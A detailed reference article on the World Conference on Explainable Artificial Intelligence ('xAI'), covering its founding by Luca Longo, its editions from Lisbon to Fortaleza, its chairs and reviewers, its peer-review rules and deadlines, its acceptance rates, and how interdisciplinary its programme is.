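# The World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence: founding, organisers and structure

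## What the conference is, how it began and what its name means

The World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence is an annual academic meeting about methods that let people understand what AI systems do and why. Luca Longo, a computer scientist then at Technological University Dublin (TU Dublin), founded it, and it first met in Lisbon in July 2023. Researchers submit papers for peer review and present the accepted ones over three days in July. The organisers shorten the name to "xAI" plus the year. The conference has no connection to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

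### Explainable AI

Many AI systems learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A bank, for instance, can train a model on its past loans to predict who will repay, and the training determines how the model combines income, debts and employment history. A large model may use millions of adjustable numbers to do this. Nobody can find the reason for a prediction by reading these numbers, so researchers call such a model a black box. A rejected applicant cannot learn from it what to change, and an auditor cannot easily tell whether it relies on something it shouldn't, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity. Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people.

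One approach, called "post-hoc", leaves the black box as it is and adds an explanation after training. SHAP, a widely used post-hoc method, is based on cooperative game theory. It treats each input as a player in a team and calculates how much each one contributed to the result. Suppose the bank's model gives the average applicant a 60% chance of repaying and gives one applicant 30%. SHAP divides the 30-point gap among the inputs. Low income might account for minus 20 points, existing debts for minus 15, and a long spell in the same job for plus 5. The bank can then turn those figures into a sentence for the applicant.

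That sentence may still be useless. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) give the example of a refusal that cites low "income" and low "character". Most people know what income is, but "character" could mean almost anything. They also point out that post-hoc methods only approximate what the model did, so a clear explanation can still be slightly inaccurate.

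The alternative is a model that people can understand from the start, which researchers call "ante-hoc" or "interpretable by design". The bank could use a short scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments, and the applicant could redo the sum. The usual objection is that simple models predict less well. In a later paper, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Longo and his co-authors (Rossberg, Kleinberg et al., 2026) accept that this loss of accuracy makes sense in theory, but argue that researchers seldom observe it in practice and that transparent models should therefore be the default.

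Their own experiment sits somewhere between the two approaches. They asked people to rate how well they understood each input in two public datasets, one about telephone customers and one about the body measurements of smokers and non-smokers. For each dataset, they trained one model on five inputs that were both informative and easy to understand, and another on the five most informative inputs, however hard to understand. The models were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees and are too complex to read at a glance, so the researchers still needed SHAP to explain them. When participants scored explanations one at a time, those based on understandable inputs scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. When participants saw both kinds side by side, they preferred the ones with understandable inputs more often than chance would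 predict. Choosing understandable inputs therefore probably helps, but not by much.

### The founding

Longo came to explainable AI through research on mental workload, the amount of effort a task demands of someone's mind. This was the subject of his 2014 doctoral thesis at Trinity College Dublin, in which he modelled workload with argumentation theory, a branch of AI that represents reasoning as arguments that new information can defeat. By June 2019, when Kelly (2019) interviewed him for the podcast episode *AI in Action E32*, he was a lecturer at TU Dublin and a researcher with the ADAPT Centre, an Irish research centre. He also set up the Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Load (AICL) Research Lab. The lab describes the human as "ultimately the final consumer" of technology and aims to measure people's cognitive load as they use it, so that AI systems can take it into account.

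Longo also works on explainable AI (XAI). He and Giulia Vilone published a review of XAI methods, then a 12-item questionnaire for users to rate the quality of an explanation. Rossberg and colleagues used an adapted version in their experiment. According to the profile *Luca Longo* from NOVA IMS, a school of Lisbon's NOVA University, he also founded Ireland's first centre for explainable AI.

There seems to be no readily available first-hand account of why he decided that the field needed its own conference. Longo (2023), in *Preface*, the introduction to the first edition's volume of shorter papers, gives the dates, describes the sessions and thanks the people who helped, but does not explain how the event came about. He discussed the conference on an Irish podcast in March 2024. The episode notes, AI Ireland's *E137 Luca Longo, Professor, AI & Cognitive Load at TU Dublin*, list its goal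 "to bridge AI understanding" among the topics, but this goal is vague and does not explain how the conference began. The conference may have grown out of his research on cognitive load, but that is an inference from his publications.

The World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence's first call for papers, *xAI 2023*, described an annual event where researchers and professionals would share knowledge and experience of explainable AI. The organisers wanted people from several disciplines, as well as industry practitioners interested in the practical, social and ethical sides of explanation. They attributed the field's growth to the complexity of models built from data and to legal requirements from "various national and international parliaments".

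The first reason is again the black-box problem. For the second, the organisers named no law. They may have meant the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, which has applied since 2018 and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions, such as a refused loan. The other candidate is the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, but it was still a draft in early 2023. The University of Malta, a partner of the second edition, repeated both reasons in its 2024 announcement and added the AI Act by name. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, about two weeks after that edition closed. Barbon (2025) circulated a call for the fourth edition that gave the same two reasons in almost the same words.

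They also wrote in 2023 that the field had begun with post-hoc methods and was "rapidly expanding" towards models that explain themselves, in particular neuro-symbolic ones, which combine neural networks with explicit rules. They gave no figures for this. Post-hoc methods are still used and studied. Longo's own group was using SHAP in 2026, and that September the XKDD workshop took the validation of explanation methods as its theme. Its organisers wrote in *8th ECML PKDD International Workshop on eXplainable Knowledge Discovery in Data Mining* that the field still has no widely accepted way to evaluate these methods.

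### What a separate conference added

That workshop was the eighth in its series, and researchers had met elsewhere to discuss explainable AI before they met in Lisbon. XKDD is held alongside ECML PKDD, a European conference on machine learning and data mining. The IJCAI Workshop on XAI is part of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the oldest general AI conferences, and has its own organisers, six of them in 2025. It reached its seventh edition in August 2024, according to a list of committee service on Drexel University's website. If it was held at most once a year, it began in 2018 or earlier. EXTRAAMAS, a workshop on explainable and transparent AI in systems of interacting software agents, has run since 2019 alongside AAMAS, the main conference on such systems.

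A workshop of this kind depends on the larger conference that hosts it, which fixes the place and the week. The programme often has to fit into a single day, and most of the audience came for the host's subject. That suits a data-mining researcher who wants to explain data-mining models, but a lawyer or psychologist with something to say about explanations has little reason to buy a ticket to a machine-learning conference for one day.

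With their own conference, Longo and his colleagues could devote all three days to explanation. Their 2023 call had seven headings: technical methods, ethics, psychology, social questions, law and administration, safety and security, and applications. These headings don't show whether lawyers and psychologists attended. The organisers could also invite outside researchers to propose themed tracks, give PhD students their own session, and publish the accepted papers in a Springer proceedings series under the conference's name. The workshops continued, and they share at least some people with the conference. The Drexel list, one academic's record of reviewing, includes both the IJCAI workshop and the World Conference.

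The word "World" in the name of the World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence reflects ambition more than any difference from an international conference. The organisers used both terms on one page of the 2023 call, heading the event "1st World Conference" and, a few lines down, "1st International Conference".

### The four editions

The conference has met every July since 2023.

| Edition | Dates | Place |
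| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 26–28 July 2023 | Lisbon, Portugal |
| 2nd | 17–19 July 2024 | Valletta, Malta |
| 3rd | 9–11 July 2025 | Istanbul, Turkey |
| 4th | 1–3 July 2026 | Fortaleza, Brazil |

The dates for Lisbon come from Longo's preface, those for Valletta from the University of Malta, and those for Istanbul from *Preface* (Biecek, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2025). The dates for Fortaleza, the first edition in the Americas, come from *4th World Conference on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, an advance notice by ATB, an agricultural research institute in Potsdam. The notice's seven headings are the same as those of 2023. Attendees not presenting a paper paid between €660 and €800, depending on how early they registered.

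In early December 2026, a call for the fifth edition, in 2027, was still hard to find. Barbon had posted the call for Fortaleza by 6 November 2025, so the new one may be late or may have been shared less widely.

Longo, the founder, moved from TU Dublin to University College Cork between the third and fourth editions. He was still at TU Dublin at the time of the Istanbul meeting. *Joint Proceedings of the xAI 2025 Late-breaking Work, Demos and Doctoral Consortium* (Biecek, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2025), the volume of the meeting's shorter papers, which he submitted on 13 August 2025, lists his Dublin affiliation. Cork's research portal also marks the 2025 preface by Biecek and colleagues as "externally published", its label for work that staff published while elsewhere. The university's 2026 announcement of his committee appointment, *Dr Luca Longo appointed to Royal Irish Academy Engineering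 and Computer Sciences*, describes him as a member of its computer science school. He therefore moved between mid-August 2025 and some point in 2026. The paper on understandable inputs by Rossberg and colleagues, first posted in October 2025, lists him at Cork, which would suggest that he moved that autumn, but authors often update their affiliations when they revise such preprints.

### The other xAI

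The x in "xAI" stands for "explainable", which the organisers often write as "eXplainable" to show where the letter comes from. They use "xAI" and "XAI" more or less interchangeably for both the field and the conference. The abbreviation is older than the conference, as DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, was running a programme called XAI in 2017.

xAI Corp., as it is convenient to call Musk's company, develops AI models, among them the chatbot Grok. The X in its name is the letter that Musk also used for X.com, SpaceX and the social network X, formerly Twitter, and has nothing to do with explanation. Musk incorporated the company in Nevada in March 2023 and presented it to the public on 12 July, two weeks before the Lisbon conference opened. By then the conference had been using its short name for months. In ISPR's *Call*, which the International Society for Presence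 Research posted on 24 February 2023, the chairs of one themed track were already inviting papers for "xAI 2023", and the organisers' own deadline for proposing such tracks had been 8 February. The conference cannot have taken its name from the company's launch. There is no evidence of influence in the other direction either, and with an abbreviation this short and this common, coincidence is explanation enough.

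Musk merged his company xAI with the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired the combined business in February 2026. A reader who sees "xAI" without context will probably still think of Musk first. To anyone who doesn't know the conference, a title such as *Joint Proceedings of the xAI 2025 Late-breaking Work, Demos and Doctoral Consortium* looks like the record of a company event. CVs can cause the same confusion. The 2025 and 2026 entries on the list at Drexel University read just "XAI Conference", which a recruiter could easily take for a developer day at Musk's firm. Capitalisation doesn't help, because the conference uses both "xAI" and "XAI". The surest sign that a text means the conference is a year straight after the name, as in "xAI 2024", or the word "explainable" nearby.

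## Who runs the conference

Luca Longo, who founded the conference, is still one of its general chairs, the people with overall responsibility. Nakanishi, a professor at Tokyo University of Technology, introduced Longo in that role when sending the 2026 call for papers to the Database Society of Japan's mailing list, but did not name the other general chairs. Nakanishi added that Longo was very keen to get papers from Japan and the rest of Asia.

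### Who decides what

The posts below the general chairs are much the same as at other computing conferences. Programme chairs organise the reviewing, and the programme committee, which the organisers also call the scientific committee, reviews the papers. In the 2026 call that Barbon circulated, the organisers also mention area chairs and senior committee members but don't define these posts. At other conferences, people in these posts usually each oversee a batch of papers, compare the reviews and recommend a decision.

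The programme committee of the World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence may reject a paper without full review if it perpetuates harmful stereotypes or rests on unethical research. This power comes from a code of ethics that has barely changed since the 2023 call, and the general chairs and organisers supervise the committee in applying it. The organising committee, the chairs and the editors may also drop an accepted paper from the proceedings if its authors ignore the reviewers' requests. It is unclear from the calls who makes the final decision to accept a paper, but it is most likely the programme chairs, as at most conferences.

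Outside researchers shape much of the programme by proposing and running special sessions. Members of BIFOLD, a Berlin institute for AI research, helped to run two in 2024, according to its event page, *2nd World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Grégoire Montavon and Lorenz Linhardt hosted one on explanations that people can act on. Marina Höhne and Kiril Bykov, with three colleagues from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, hosted another on explanations built from concepts, such as "stripes" in a picture of a zebra, instead of single pixels. Verena Klös chaired a track on software engineering and served as inclusion and accessibility chair, according to TU Dresden's *2nd World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

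By 2026 the conference had enough special sessions to need a separate chair for them. ADAPT (2026), the Irish research centre where Longo once worked, reported that Ruairi O'Reilly of Munster Technological University had taken this job and that the conference had accepted 18 sessions. O'Reilly also chaired the healthcare session. ADAPT did not explain how the organisers chose the 18. Some hosts run their sessions again. In *CFP*, a call for papers, Asadi (2025) announced the second edition of a session on AI systems that make a series of decisions over time.

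Late-breaking work, demos and the doctoral consortium have their own reviewers. Luis Paulo Reis of the University of Porto and Sarah Jane Delany of TU Dublin chaired the doctoral consortium in 2023, according to Longo's preface that year. The 2025 preface, by Biecek, Nowaczyk, Kutyniok and Longo, lists the consortium's 11 committee members and nine mentors.

Least is known about the local organisers. The University of Malta got reduced fees for its staff in return for its partnership in 2024, and named one of its academics, Charlie Abela, as the contact for questions. It is harder to find out who handled local organisation in Lisbon, Istanbul or Fortaleza. Host countries have also supplied few of the reviewers for the smaller tracks. The reviewer lists included nobody from a Portuguese institution in 2023, a Maltese one in 2024 or a Turkish one in 2025.

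### Chairs and editors by edition

Springer publishes the main papers in volumes. The shorter papers go into a companion volume on CEUR-WS, a free online publisher of proceedings. A dash in the table means no name is readily available.

| Edition | Editors of the main volumes | Editors of the companion volume | Other named roles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Luca Longo | Luca Longo | Luis Paulo Reis and Sarah Jane Delany, doctoral consortium chairs |
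| 2024 | Luca Longo, Sebastian Lapuschkin, Christin Seifert | Luca Longo, Weiru Liu, Grégoire Montavon | Verena Klös, inclusion and accessibility chair and chair of the software engineering track |
| 2025 | Riccardo Guidotti, Ute Schmid, Luca Longo | Przemysław Biecek, Slawomir Nowaczyk, Gitta Kutyniok, Luca Longo | — |
| 2026 | — | — | Luca Longo, one of the general chairs; Ruairi O'Reilly, special sessions chair |

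For 2023, the names of the main volumes' editors come from *World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)*, an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp. For the next two editions, they come from the catalogue pages of *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Longo, Lapuschkin and Seifert, 2024) and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Guidotti, Schmid and Longo, 2026). None of these pages lists anyone as a chair, but the organisers state in the 2026 call that the general and programme chairs edit the Springer volumes. If they followed the same rule earlier, Lapuschkin, Seifert, Guidotti and Schmid were also chairs, most likely programme chairs. There is no such rule for the companion volumes, so the titles of Liu, Montavon, Biecek, Nowaczyk and Kutyniok are less certain.

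The conference seems to be led by its founder, Longo, who has shared more of the work each year. He edited everything alone in 2023, with four other people in 2024 and with five in 2025. His name came first among the main editors in 2024 and last in 2025. Neither list is alphabetical, so the change probably means that Guidotti and Schmid did more of the work, or that he wanted them to get the credit.

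Longo is the only person who has edited volumes every year. Nine others have edited with him, each for a single edition. He also submitted both companion volumes to the publisher: *xAI-2024 Late-breaking Work, Demos and Doctoral Consortium Joint Proceedings* (Longo, Liu and Montavon, 2024) and the 2025 volume by Biecek and colleagues. In 2025 he was the corresponding author of the preface, although his name came last of the four.

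Most of Longo's co-editors had helped with the conference before. Liu and Montavon reviewed for the smaller tracks in 2023 and co-edited the companion volume in 2024. Guidotti and Schmid were listed among the doctoral consortium's committee members and mentors in 2024 and edited the main volumes in 2025. Former editors also tend to stay on in lesser roles. In 2025, Lapuschkin, Seifert and Montavon were mentors, and Liu was a reviewer. All nine co-editors worked at European institutions, five of them in Germany. There is no record of who invited them, but Longo is the most likely person.

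### The missing steering committee

A steering committee sets a conference's direction from one edition to the next. It typically chooses the host cities and the next chairs, and often includes former chairs. This conference does not seem to have a published steering committee. The organisers mention many posts in their 2023 and 2026 calls, but no steering committee, and they do not thank one in the prefaces to the companion volumes. One may still exist, or Longo may consult former editors instead.

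Without a published committee, outsiders cannot tell who chose Istanbul or Fortaleza, who appoints the general chairs and for how long, or who would take over if Longo stopped. They also cannot tell who owns the conference's name or where an author could complain about a general chair. When a learned society owns a conference, its rules usually settle such matters, but no society appears to own this one. TU Dublin does not seem to own it either, since Longo was still a general chair of the edition that followed his move to Cork.

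The two calls for papers also contain no rule on submissions from organisers or their students. This matters because organisers' roles overlap. Lapuschkin, for example, hosted a special track in the same year that he co-edited the volumes containing its papers. The chairs may handle conflicts of interest in EasyChair, the conference's submission software, which lets organisers block people's access to papers in which they have an interest.

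Informal arrangements like these are common at young conferences, and a founder who knows everyone can get things done quickly. The arrangements become riskier as a conference grows, because more authors depend on decisions made by people they cannot identify.

### The reviewers

The main programme committee must be large. Guidotti and colleagues selected the 96 full papers of 2025 from 224 submissions. At two reviews per paper, the minimum in the 2026 rules, that would mean about 450 reviews, or 150 reviewers with three papers each. Under the 2026 rules, every senior author with a PhD who submits a paper joins the pool of potential reviewers, unless they already help the conference in another way. The rule, which was not in the 2023 call, eases the shortage of reviewers but also makes the committee increasingly resemble the people who already submit.

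The prefaces name every reviewer for the smaller tracks and give their employers. The table below groups these reviewers by their employer's country. The 2023 figures cover all three smaller tracks, while the 2024 and 2025 figures cover only late-breaking work and demos.

| Edition | Reviewers | Germany | Italy | France | Rest of Europe | Outside Europe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
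| 2023 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 2024 | 36 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 2025 | 45 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 21 | 1 |

The group nearly tripled in two years and spread across more of Europe, but its only reviewer outside Europe in 2025 was Sheikh Rabiul Islam of Rutgers University in the United States. The doctoral consortium's committee and mentors included one person in New Zealand and another in the United States, so three of the 65 people in these groups worked outside Europe. None worked in Latin America, where the conference met a year later. These figures exclude the main committee, which may be more varied.

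The lists also show that the conference has come to rely less on Longo's own department for reviewers. Three of the 16 reviewers in 2023 worked at TU Dublin, compared with none of the 36 who reviewed late-breaking work and demos in 2024 and one of the 45 in 2025. A core of regular reviewers has also formed. Longo and his two co-editors listed 36 reviewers in 2024, and at least 19 of them appear again in 2025.

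The reviewer lists rarely give a department, so sorting the reviewers by discipline is harder, but most seem to be computer scientists. The exceptions include Monica Palmirani, who works on law and computing in Bologna and reviewed in both 2024 and 2025, and two scholars from Paderborn University, Tobias Matzner in media studies and Suzana Alpsancar in philosophy. A few reviewers work outside universities, for example at the Italian software companies Rulex and Aitek or at Geneva's university hospital.

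### Fees, sponsors and open access

Registration fees are probably the main source of income, but there seem to be no published accounts. For Fortaleza, ATB listed fees of €660 to €800 for people without a paper. Students and members of the doctoral consortium paid less, but had to buy a separate ticket for the evening event. Every accepted paper must also have at least one author who registers and pays. One €660 registration for each of the 96 papers in the 2025 volumes would bring in about €63,000. This is a rough estimate, since authors may pay a different rate and many are students.

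The European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI), a federation of national AI societies, says it sponsored the 2024 edition. It does not give the amount or mention any role in running the conference.

The 2025 proceedings had a different backer. All five Springer volumes are open access (free to read). OAPEN, an online library of open-access academic books, lists "Poetic Evolution LDA, Portugal", a limited company, as the funder of Parts II and IV. OAPEN's entries do not include the amount paid, the company's business or its connection to the conference. For 2026 the organisers told authors who wanted open access to pay Springer a fee themselves, so the funding may have been for the Istanbul volumes only.

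## How work is submitted, reviewed and published

Researchers send finished papers to the main track or to a special session. Work in progress, software demonstrations and PhD students' plans go to three smaller tracks.

### The main track

Anyone with finished research on explainable AI can submit to the main track, including people in industry. In the 2023 call for papers, the organisers set page ranges for three kinds of paper, counting references and appendices. They wrote that they would not require a strict page count, because authors have different writing styles.

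Full articles, of 12 to 24 pages, had to make "original and substantial contributions of lasting value". Short articles, of 8 to 12 pages, were for smaller but complete studies. Extended abstracts, of 4 to 8 pages, had to present a problem and its solution so that a reader could understand them in less than an hour. They did not have to include future work, or any details of proofs or software that reviewers would find plausible anyway.

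At least three members of the programme committee reviewed each paper. The review was double-blind, so authors took their names off the paper and cited their own earlier work in the third person. If they did not, the committee could reject the paper unread. Authors could not submit a paper that another conference or journal was considering. Researchers in this field often test explanations on volunteers, and anyone who had run a study on people had to say which ethics body had approved it, or why none had.

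Springer published the accepted papers in Communications in Computer and Information Science (CCIS), its series for computer science conference proceedings. Springer welcomes short papers on work in progress in this series, but the conference organisers keep such work out of the main track.

By the time Barbon circulated the 2026 call, the organisers had changed much of this.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
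| Full articles | 12–24 pages | 14–24 pages |
| Short articles | 8–12 pages | 10–14 pages |
| Extended abstracts | 4–8 pages | No longer offered |
| Type of review | Double-blind | Single-blind, but authors may withhold their names |
| Reviewers per paper | At least three | At least two |
| Submissions per author | No stated limit | Four |
| Paper deadline to decision | 17 days | 21 days |
| Decision to final version | 7 days | 6 days |

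The organisers gave no reasons for these changes in the call, and it is unclear whether they made them all at once. Dropping extended abstracts probably made little difference, because authors seem to prefer long papers. In the fifth volume of the 2025 proceedings, edited by Guidotti and colleagues, the shortest of the 18 papers is 14 pages long, and 15 are longer than 20 pages.

The move to single-blind review matters more, because a reviewer who can see the authors' names may give a well-known group the benefit of the doubt and be harder on a student from an unfamiliar university. Authors can still withhold their names, but this protects them less when it is optional, because an unsigned paper stands out if most others are signed.

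Cutting the minimum from three reviewers per paper to two would save 224 reviews with 224 submissions, the number in 2025. But when two reviewers disagree, there is no third opinion unless the chairs ask for one.

The 2026 call also prohibits listing a language model as an author. Authors who use one to write are responsible for any errors or plagiarism, and they have to describe its output in the paper only if that output is part of what they studied. The wording is probably a few years old, since it mentions Bard, a chatbot that Google renamed Gemini in February 2024. The organisers set no rule for reviewers who use AI.

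### Three weeks from deadline to decision

Authors had to upload their papers for the 2026 edition by 1 February. From 2 to 4 February, reviewers bid for papers by marking the ones they wanted to review. The chairs then had to assign the papers, and reviews were due on 20 February, which left reviewers 16 days at most. A reviewer with three full articles might have had 72 pages to read in that time.

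The chairs had even less time, as they had to send decisions on 22 February, two days after the reviews were due. The 20th was a Friday, so they had a weekend to decide on probably a couple of hundred papers. They can't have had much time to chase late reviews or find a third reviewer for a disputed paper. The timetable also had no period for authors to reply to reviewers, which some larger conferences allow.

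After acceptance, authors had six days to revise their papers, upload the final version and pay. That is enough time to rewrite a confusing section or redraw a figure, but not to run a new user study. So if reviewers find a serious flaw in an experiment, the chairs have to either reject the paper or accept it with the flaw.

The hurry seems avoidable, because the conference opened on 1 July, more than four months after the decisions, and Springer was not due to publish until September or October. Early decisions help people who need a visa or travel money for Brazil, but two more weeks of reviewing would still have left them almost four months.

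Even so, the schedule has become slightly easier. The organisers allowed 17 days from the paper deadline to the decision in 2023, with three reviews per paper, and 19 days in 2025. GDR IASIS, a research network of the CNRS, France's national research centre, posted the same 2026 dates as Barbon. There is no sign of an extension, but the dates may have slipped, as they often do at computing conferences.

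### Special sessions

Researchers who want to run a special session propose a theme to the organisers. In 2023 the organisers promised an answer within a week of the deadline. For the 2026 conference, proposals were due on 15 November 2025, nine days after Barbon circulated the call, and the organisers promised to reply by "November 31" [sic].

Successful hosts write their own call for papers and advertise it in their circles. For example, ISPR, a society that studies people's sense of presence in virtual environments, advertised a 2023 track to members who might never have seen the general call. Authors submit full or short articles through EasyChair, as for the main track, and choose the session's name from a list of topics.

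The hosts' themes often become section headings in the proceedings. ISPR's track was called "Interdisciplinary Perspectives on XAI", and the first volume of 2023 opens with a section on interdisciplinary perspectives, approaches and strategies. The 2025 proceedings have a section on sequential decisions, the subject of Asadi's session.

Special sessions may well supply most of the programme. ADAPT reported 18 of them for 2026. At a rough guess of five papers each, they would have 90 papers in total, almost as many as Springer published from any earlier edition.

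### One track from call to print

The 2025 track on explainable and interactive hybrid decision making is an example of this process. In hybrid decision making, a person and an AI system reach a decision together. For instance, a model that reads X-rays might learn to pass the doubtful ones to a radiologist, who would want to know why. Chiara Natali of the University of Milano-Bicocca posted the call, *xAI25 Conference Special Track*, to the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR). Papers were due on 28 February 2025, decisions on 19 March and final versions on 26 March.

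The fifth Springer volume has a section with exactly the same name as the track, containing five papers on pages 201 to 313. Four deal with people's judgements, such as how closely human and machine assessments of newborn babies' pain agree. The other, on finding similar verses in the Quran, fits the track's theme less closely, though it uses an ontology (a structured description of the concepts in a subject) and the hosts had asked for explanations based on ontologies. The editors may have moved papers between sections, so these five may not be exactly the papers that the track accepted. The number of papers it rejected is unknown.

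These papers were probably reviewed under the same rules as main-track papers, but not necessarily by the same reviewers. The submission rules in AoIR's call are almost identical to the main track's, and the dates include the same short bidding period. The organisers were more explicit in 2026, when they required at least two reviewers for every paper and mentioned separate programme committees for the main track and the special tracks.

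Specialists on a separate committee are more likely to notice when a paper repeats earlier work or uses the wrong test, but the session's hosts want to fill it and may know many of the people who submit. Springer publishes the papers from both routes together, and a section heading is the only hint of which committee reviewed them.

### Late-breaking work, demos and the doctoral consortium

Late-breaking work is for unfinished research, such as first results, prototypes or projects that have just begun. Authors present it as posters. Demo presenters must have built and tested their system, which can be a commercial product or a research prototype, and they get a stand at the conference. The doctoral consortium is for PhD students, who submit a proposal describing their research.

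The numbers of accepted contributions come from the prefaces by Longo for 2023, by Longo, Liu and Montavon for 2024, and by Biecek, Longo and colleagues for 2025.

| Edition | Late-breaking papers | Demos | Doctoral proposals | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 25 | 4 | 11 | 40 |
| 2024 | 33 | 7 | 18 | 58 |
| 2025 | 32 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

The editors did not give the number of submissions, so it is impossible to say how selective these tracks are.

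The late-breaking work, demo and doctoral consortium tracks have all used single-blind review since 2023, when the main track was still double-blind. That makes sense for the doctoral consortium, which aims to advise a particular student, and for demos, where a reviewer could often identify the system anyway. The case is weaker for late-breaking papers, which reviewers could judge without knowing who wrote them.

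In 2026, late-breaking papers were due on 7 March, 13 days after the main-track decisions. Authors whose full papers had been rejected therefore had time to shorten and resubmit them, although the organisers did not say that this was the purpose. Decisions followed on 31 March, so the chairs had 24 days to handle these papers, three more than they had for the much longer main-track papers. For late-breaking papers in 2023, the organisers mistakenly promised decisions on 6 May for papers due on 28 May. They probably meant 6 June.

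The doctoral consortium has changed most in format. In 2023 Grégoire Montavon and Paolo Giudici gave tutorials on topics such as forming a hypothesis and setting the limits of a project. The 2024 consortium had three 90-minute sessions, one for short talks by the students and two for lectures and exercises on research design. In 2025 the organisers gave more time to individual advice, with nine mentors for 14 students. Four or five students spoke and took questions in each of three sessions, then met experienced researchers in small groups to discuss topics such as how to narrow a research question, where to publish and what to do after the PhD.

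Accepted work takes a few months to appear in the companion volumes at CEUR-WS. Longo and colleagues submitted the 2024 volume on 10 September, and it came out on 19 October, three months after the meeting ended.

In 2023, researchers could also propose panel discussions. Proposals were due on 21 May, well after the paper deadline, and panel leaders had to register by 6 June. The organisers did not describe a way to publish the discussions. Panels do not appear in the 2026 call, so the organisers may have dropped them or begun arranging them privately.

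### How many papers get in

The figures below come from Springer's descriptions of the volumes edited by Longo in 2023, by Longo, Lapuschkin and Seifert in 2024, and by Guidotti and colleagues in 2025.

| Edition | Submissions | Papers published | Acceptance rate | Volumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 220 | 94 | 43% | 3 |
| 2024 | 204 | 95 | 47% | 4 |
| 2025 | 224 | 96 | 43% | 5 |

The proceedings for 2026 were still hard to find in early December, although the organisers had planned them for September or October.

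The number of papers has barely changed, even though the proceedings fill more volumes. Springer put about 31 papers in each volume in 2023 and about 19 in 2025.

The 2023 rate may not be comparable with the other two, because the publisher counted 220 "qualified submissions" that year and plain "submissions" afterwards. "Qualified" could mean that the organisers had already removed papers that were incomplete or off the subject. If they had removed 20, for example, the rate for everything submitted would be 94 out of 240, or 39%. The word may also mean nothing in particular, as the publisher does not write these descriptions very carefully. In the 2025 description, it called the Istanbul meeting the "Second World Conference" just below a title with the word "Third", probably because someone reused the text from 2024.

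At these rates, the conference rejects more than half of the papers submitted. It still accepts a larger share than NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, which usually accepts about a quarter. But an acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality unless one also knows how good the submissions were. A specialist conference may receive fewer hopeless papers than a famous one, which may attract many people just trying their luck. The rate also doesn't show whether the reviewers picked the right papers, which is the main concern when they have 16 days.

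The number of places in the programme may affect acceptance as much as the standard of the papers. The conference published 94, 95 and 96 papers in three successive years, even though submissions fell by 16 and then rose by 20. If the chairs had accepted 43% in 2024, as they did in the other two years, they would have taken about 88 papers instead of 95. That difference could easily be chance, but the totals are what one would expect if the chairs were filling a three-day programme with room for about 95 papers. If so, a borderline paper had a slightly better chance in 2024 because fewer people submitted.

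## How interdisciplinary the conference is

The organisers of the World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence describe it as "multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary" in the 2023 call for papers and in a 2026 call that Carlos Ferreira posted to a machine-learning mailing list. The disciplines they name are computer science, psychology, philosophy, law and social science.

A conference is multidisciplinary if people from several fields attend, even if each group keeps to its own work, while research is interdisciplinary if it combines several fields to address one problem. For example, a lawyer and a programmer who give separate talks about loan refusals make a programme multidisciplinary, but if they design the refusal letter together, their work is interdisciplinary.

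An explanation succeeds only if somebody understands it, and computer scientists can't settle that alone. When a bank uses a model to refuse an application, they can check whether the reasons in the refusal letter match what the model did. Psychologists can study whether the applicant understands those reasons, and lawyers can assess whether the letter satisfies the law. *GFGE* (2026), a paper on unifying explanation methods, draws on philosophy and psychology to make the similar point that the recipient's beliefs, expectations and background knowledge shape an explanation.

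### The topics in the calls

The 2023 call has 145 suggested topics in seven groups.

| Group | Topics | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical methods | 47 | Explaining graph neural networks |
| Applications | 26 | Medical diagnosis |
| Psychological notions and concepts | 24 | Questionnaires for users |
| Ethical considerations | 21 | Detecting deceptive explanations |
| Social examinations | 9 | Adapting explanations to target groups |
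| Legal and administrative considerations | 9 | Human rights to an explanation |
| Safety and security | 9 | Explaining malware detection |

Psychology, ethics, social questions and law account for 63 of the listed topics (43%), compared with 32% for technical methods. The headings make the list look more varied than it is, because the ethics group includes data fusion and time series, which are technical subjects, and the psychology group includes the "soundness & stability" of explanation methods.

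### What the proceedings contain

The proceedings are a better test of how interdisciplinary the conference is than the call for papers. The table below sorts their sections by title. A section counts as human-centred if its title mentions people, their decisions or responsible AI, and as technical if it names only methods, types of data or areas of application. The 2023 titles come from dblp's contents lists for the first three volumes, and the 2025 titles from the description of the set edited by Guidotti and colleagues.

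| Type of section | 2023 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | 6 (67%) | 15 (75%) |
| Human-centred | 2 (22%) | 4 (20%) |
| Legal | 0 | 1 (5%), shared with finance |
| Philosophical | 0 | 0 |
| Interdisciplinary in general | 1 (11%) | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 20 |

The balance hardly changed. One of the two human-centred sections of 2023 combined human-AI collaboration with graph neural networks, and most of its papers were technical. Counting that section as technical would make the 2023 technical share 78%, slightly above that of 2025.

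Section titles are a crude guide. Judging by the papers' own titles, only 18 of the 94 from 2023 (19%) are mainly about something other than techniques and their applications. Fifteen deal with what people need from explanations or how they respond to them, two with the concept of explanation, and one with governance, specifically what statutory professions would mean for explainable AI. A broader count would add two papers on detecting unfairness, one on vaccination and one on misinformation, for a total of 22 (23%). Some papers with technical titles may include user studies, so the true figure could be higher.

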